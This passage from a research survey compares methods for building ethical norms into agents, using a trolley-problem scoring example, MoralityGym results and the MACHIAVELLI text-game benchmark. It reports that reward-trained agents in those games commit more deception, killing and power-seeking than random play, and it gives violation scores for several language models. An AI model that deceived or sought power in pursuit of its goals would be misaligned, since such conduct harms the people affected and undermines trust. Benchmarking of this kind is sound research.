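$$\mathcal{M} = \frac{\sum_i w_i M_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_k = 1, \qquad w_{i-1} = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(1 + \sum_{j=i}^{k} w_j\right)$$

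The lowest of the $k$ norms has a weight of 1, and $\beta$ is the smallest difference in a norm's score that should matter. With two norms and $\beta = 0.01$, the weights are 200 and 1.

In one problem, a trolley is about to kill five people. The agent can do nothing, flip a switch so that the trolley kills three others, or push a bystander in front of it, which kills only the bystander. One norm forbids harming a person directly, and the other calls for as few deaths as possible. If the second norm's score is 1 minus a fifth of the number of deaths, the overall scores are:

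| Action | Score if avoiding direct harm ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The formula orders the actions as intended under both rankings. But when avoiding direct harm ranks first, saving two lives raises the score by only 0.002, so the score can be nearly perfect despite serious failures on lower-ranked norms.

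Rosen and colleagues tested five agents and published average scores for 14 combinations of scenario and ranking. Averaging those 14 scores gives:

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| PPO with a fixed penalty for moral costs | 0.91 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0.74 |
| Random actions | 0.45 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian | 0.25 |
| PPO with the task reward only | 0.23 |

The fixed penalty came first in all 14 combinations, and the Lagrangian method did worse than random actions in 13 of them. A random agent sometimes pulls a lever that saves people, but an agent trained mainly to reach its goal may learn to ignore the levers.

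Weighted sums did well here, but the comparison wasn't even. Their penalty used the same norm weights as the final score, so the agent trained on almost exactly what the test measured. The constrained methods had to keep the same penalties at zero, which no policy can do in a problem where every option harms somebody. They also ran on a different software library, mostly with default settings. Their low scores may therefore be a poor guide to how they would perform with a limit they could reach.

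The test also included no lexicographic method, although its norms are ranked. A small worked example from Shakerinava and colleagues suggests that such a method could help. With safety ranked strictly first, an agent goes around an unsafe area, but with a penalty, or a limit that tolerates some risk, it can go straight through.

### Text adventures and language models

An older test, MACHIAVELLI, measures unethical behaviour in 134 text adventure games. Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced it in 2023, with labels for acts such as killing, deception and seeking power. They reported results on 30 games chosen because agents trained for reward behaved badly in them, so these games exaggerate how often success and ethics conflict.

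Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, compared two remedies on ten of these games. The "artificial conscience" from the 2023 work lowers an action's estimated value during training if a classifier predicts that it is harmful. Their own method leaves the trained agent alone and mixes its action probabilities with those that a classifier recommends:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{reward}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{ethics}}(a)$$

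| Agent | Share of available points | Violations (random agent = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0% | 100 |
| Trained for reward only | 29.7% | 162 |
| Artificial conscience | 27.7% | 106 |
| Mixed, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 15.6% | 100 |
| Mixed, $\alpha = 1$ | 11.9% | 95 |

Mujtaba and colleagues emphasise that mixing led to fewer violations and needs no retraining. But the artificial conscience removed most of the excess violations and kept 93% of the points, while mixing at $\alpha = 0.5$ lost almost half of the points. Mixing did better on the specific violation it targeted. At $\alpha = 1$, it cut deception to 65, compared with 98 for the artificial conscience. Suppressing one kind of violation could encourage another, because deception is often an alternative to killing in the games.

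Recent language models do only slightly better than random choice on this test. Inspect Evals' *MACHIAVELLI* page lists June 2026 violation scores of 92 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 95 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 93 for the small model Qwen3-4B. *porting machiavelli to inspect*, by the programmer who adapted the test, explains that each model played each game once and saw only the current scene, with no record of earlier events. The scores also can't show which family of methods works best, because the models' training differed in many other ways.

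*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives a more direct comparison. Training a language model with PPO on an equally weighted sum of three rewards raised helpfulness from 0.58 to 0.68, but lowered honesty from 0.30 to 0.29 and truthfulness from 0.19 to 0.15. The paper's own method, which keeps the preferences for each objective separate, improved all three, to 0.64, 0.37 and 0.25. These scores add up to 1.26, compared with 1.11 for PPO. If the test scores are on the same scale as the training rewards, PPO did not maximise its own weighted sum, and the result would be evidence against that training run more than against weighted sums in general.

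### Comparisons that nobody has made

These experiments can't rank the families overall, because each leaves out important competitors. The Craftax study had no action filter, no agent trained directly on its worst episodes and no method like Sauté RL. MoralityGym had no per-episode utility. Tests of new ethical methods are often even narrower. For example, Varys and colleagues compared HAVA only with reduced versions of itself, not with a calculated ethical weight or a normative supervisor.

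Shared tests would make the families easier to compare, but Vishwanath and colleagues found only one type of example in wide use, in which several agents have to share resources fairly. Many other papers used grids with forbidden squares, which are hard to distinguish from ordinary safety tests. The usual baseline is an agent without any ethics, and beating it shows only that the ethical component has some effect.

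In most of these tests, researchers also wrote the rules and trained the agent with an accurate signal of each violation. In Craftax, a dead cow can be detected by comparing two states of the game. But the game's rule about force depends only on distance, so shooting back at a distant archer counts as a violation. A hospital would have to detect from camera images whether its courier had come too close to a patient, and decide whether a nurse's call excused this. Errors in those judgements could easily matter more than the difference between 1.04 and 1.14 violations.
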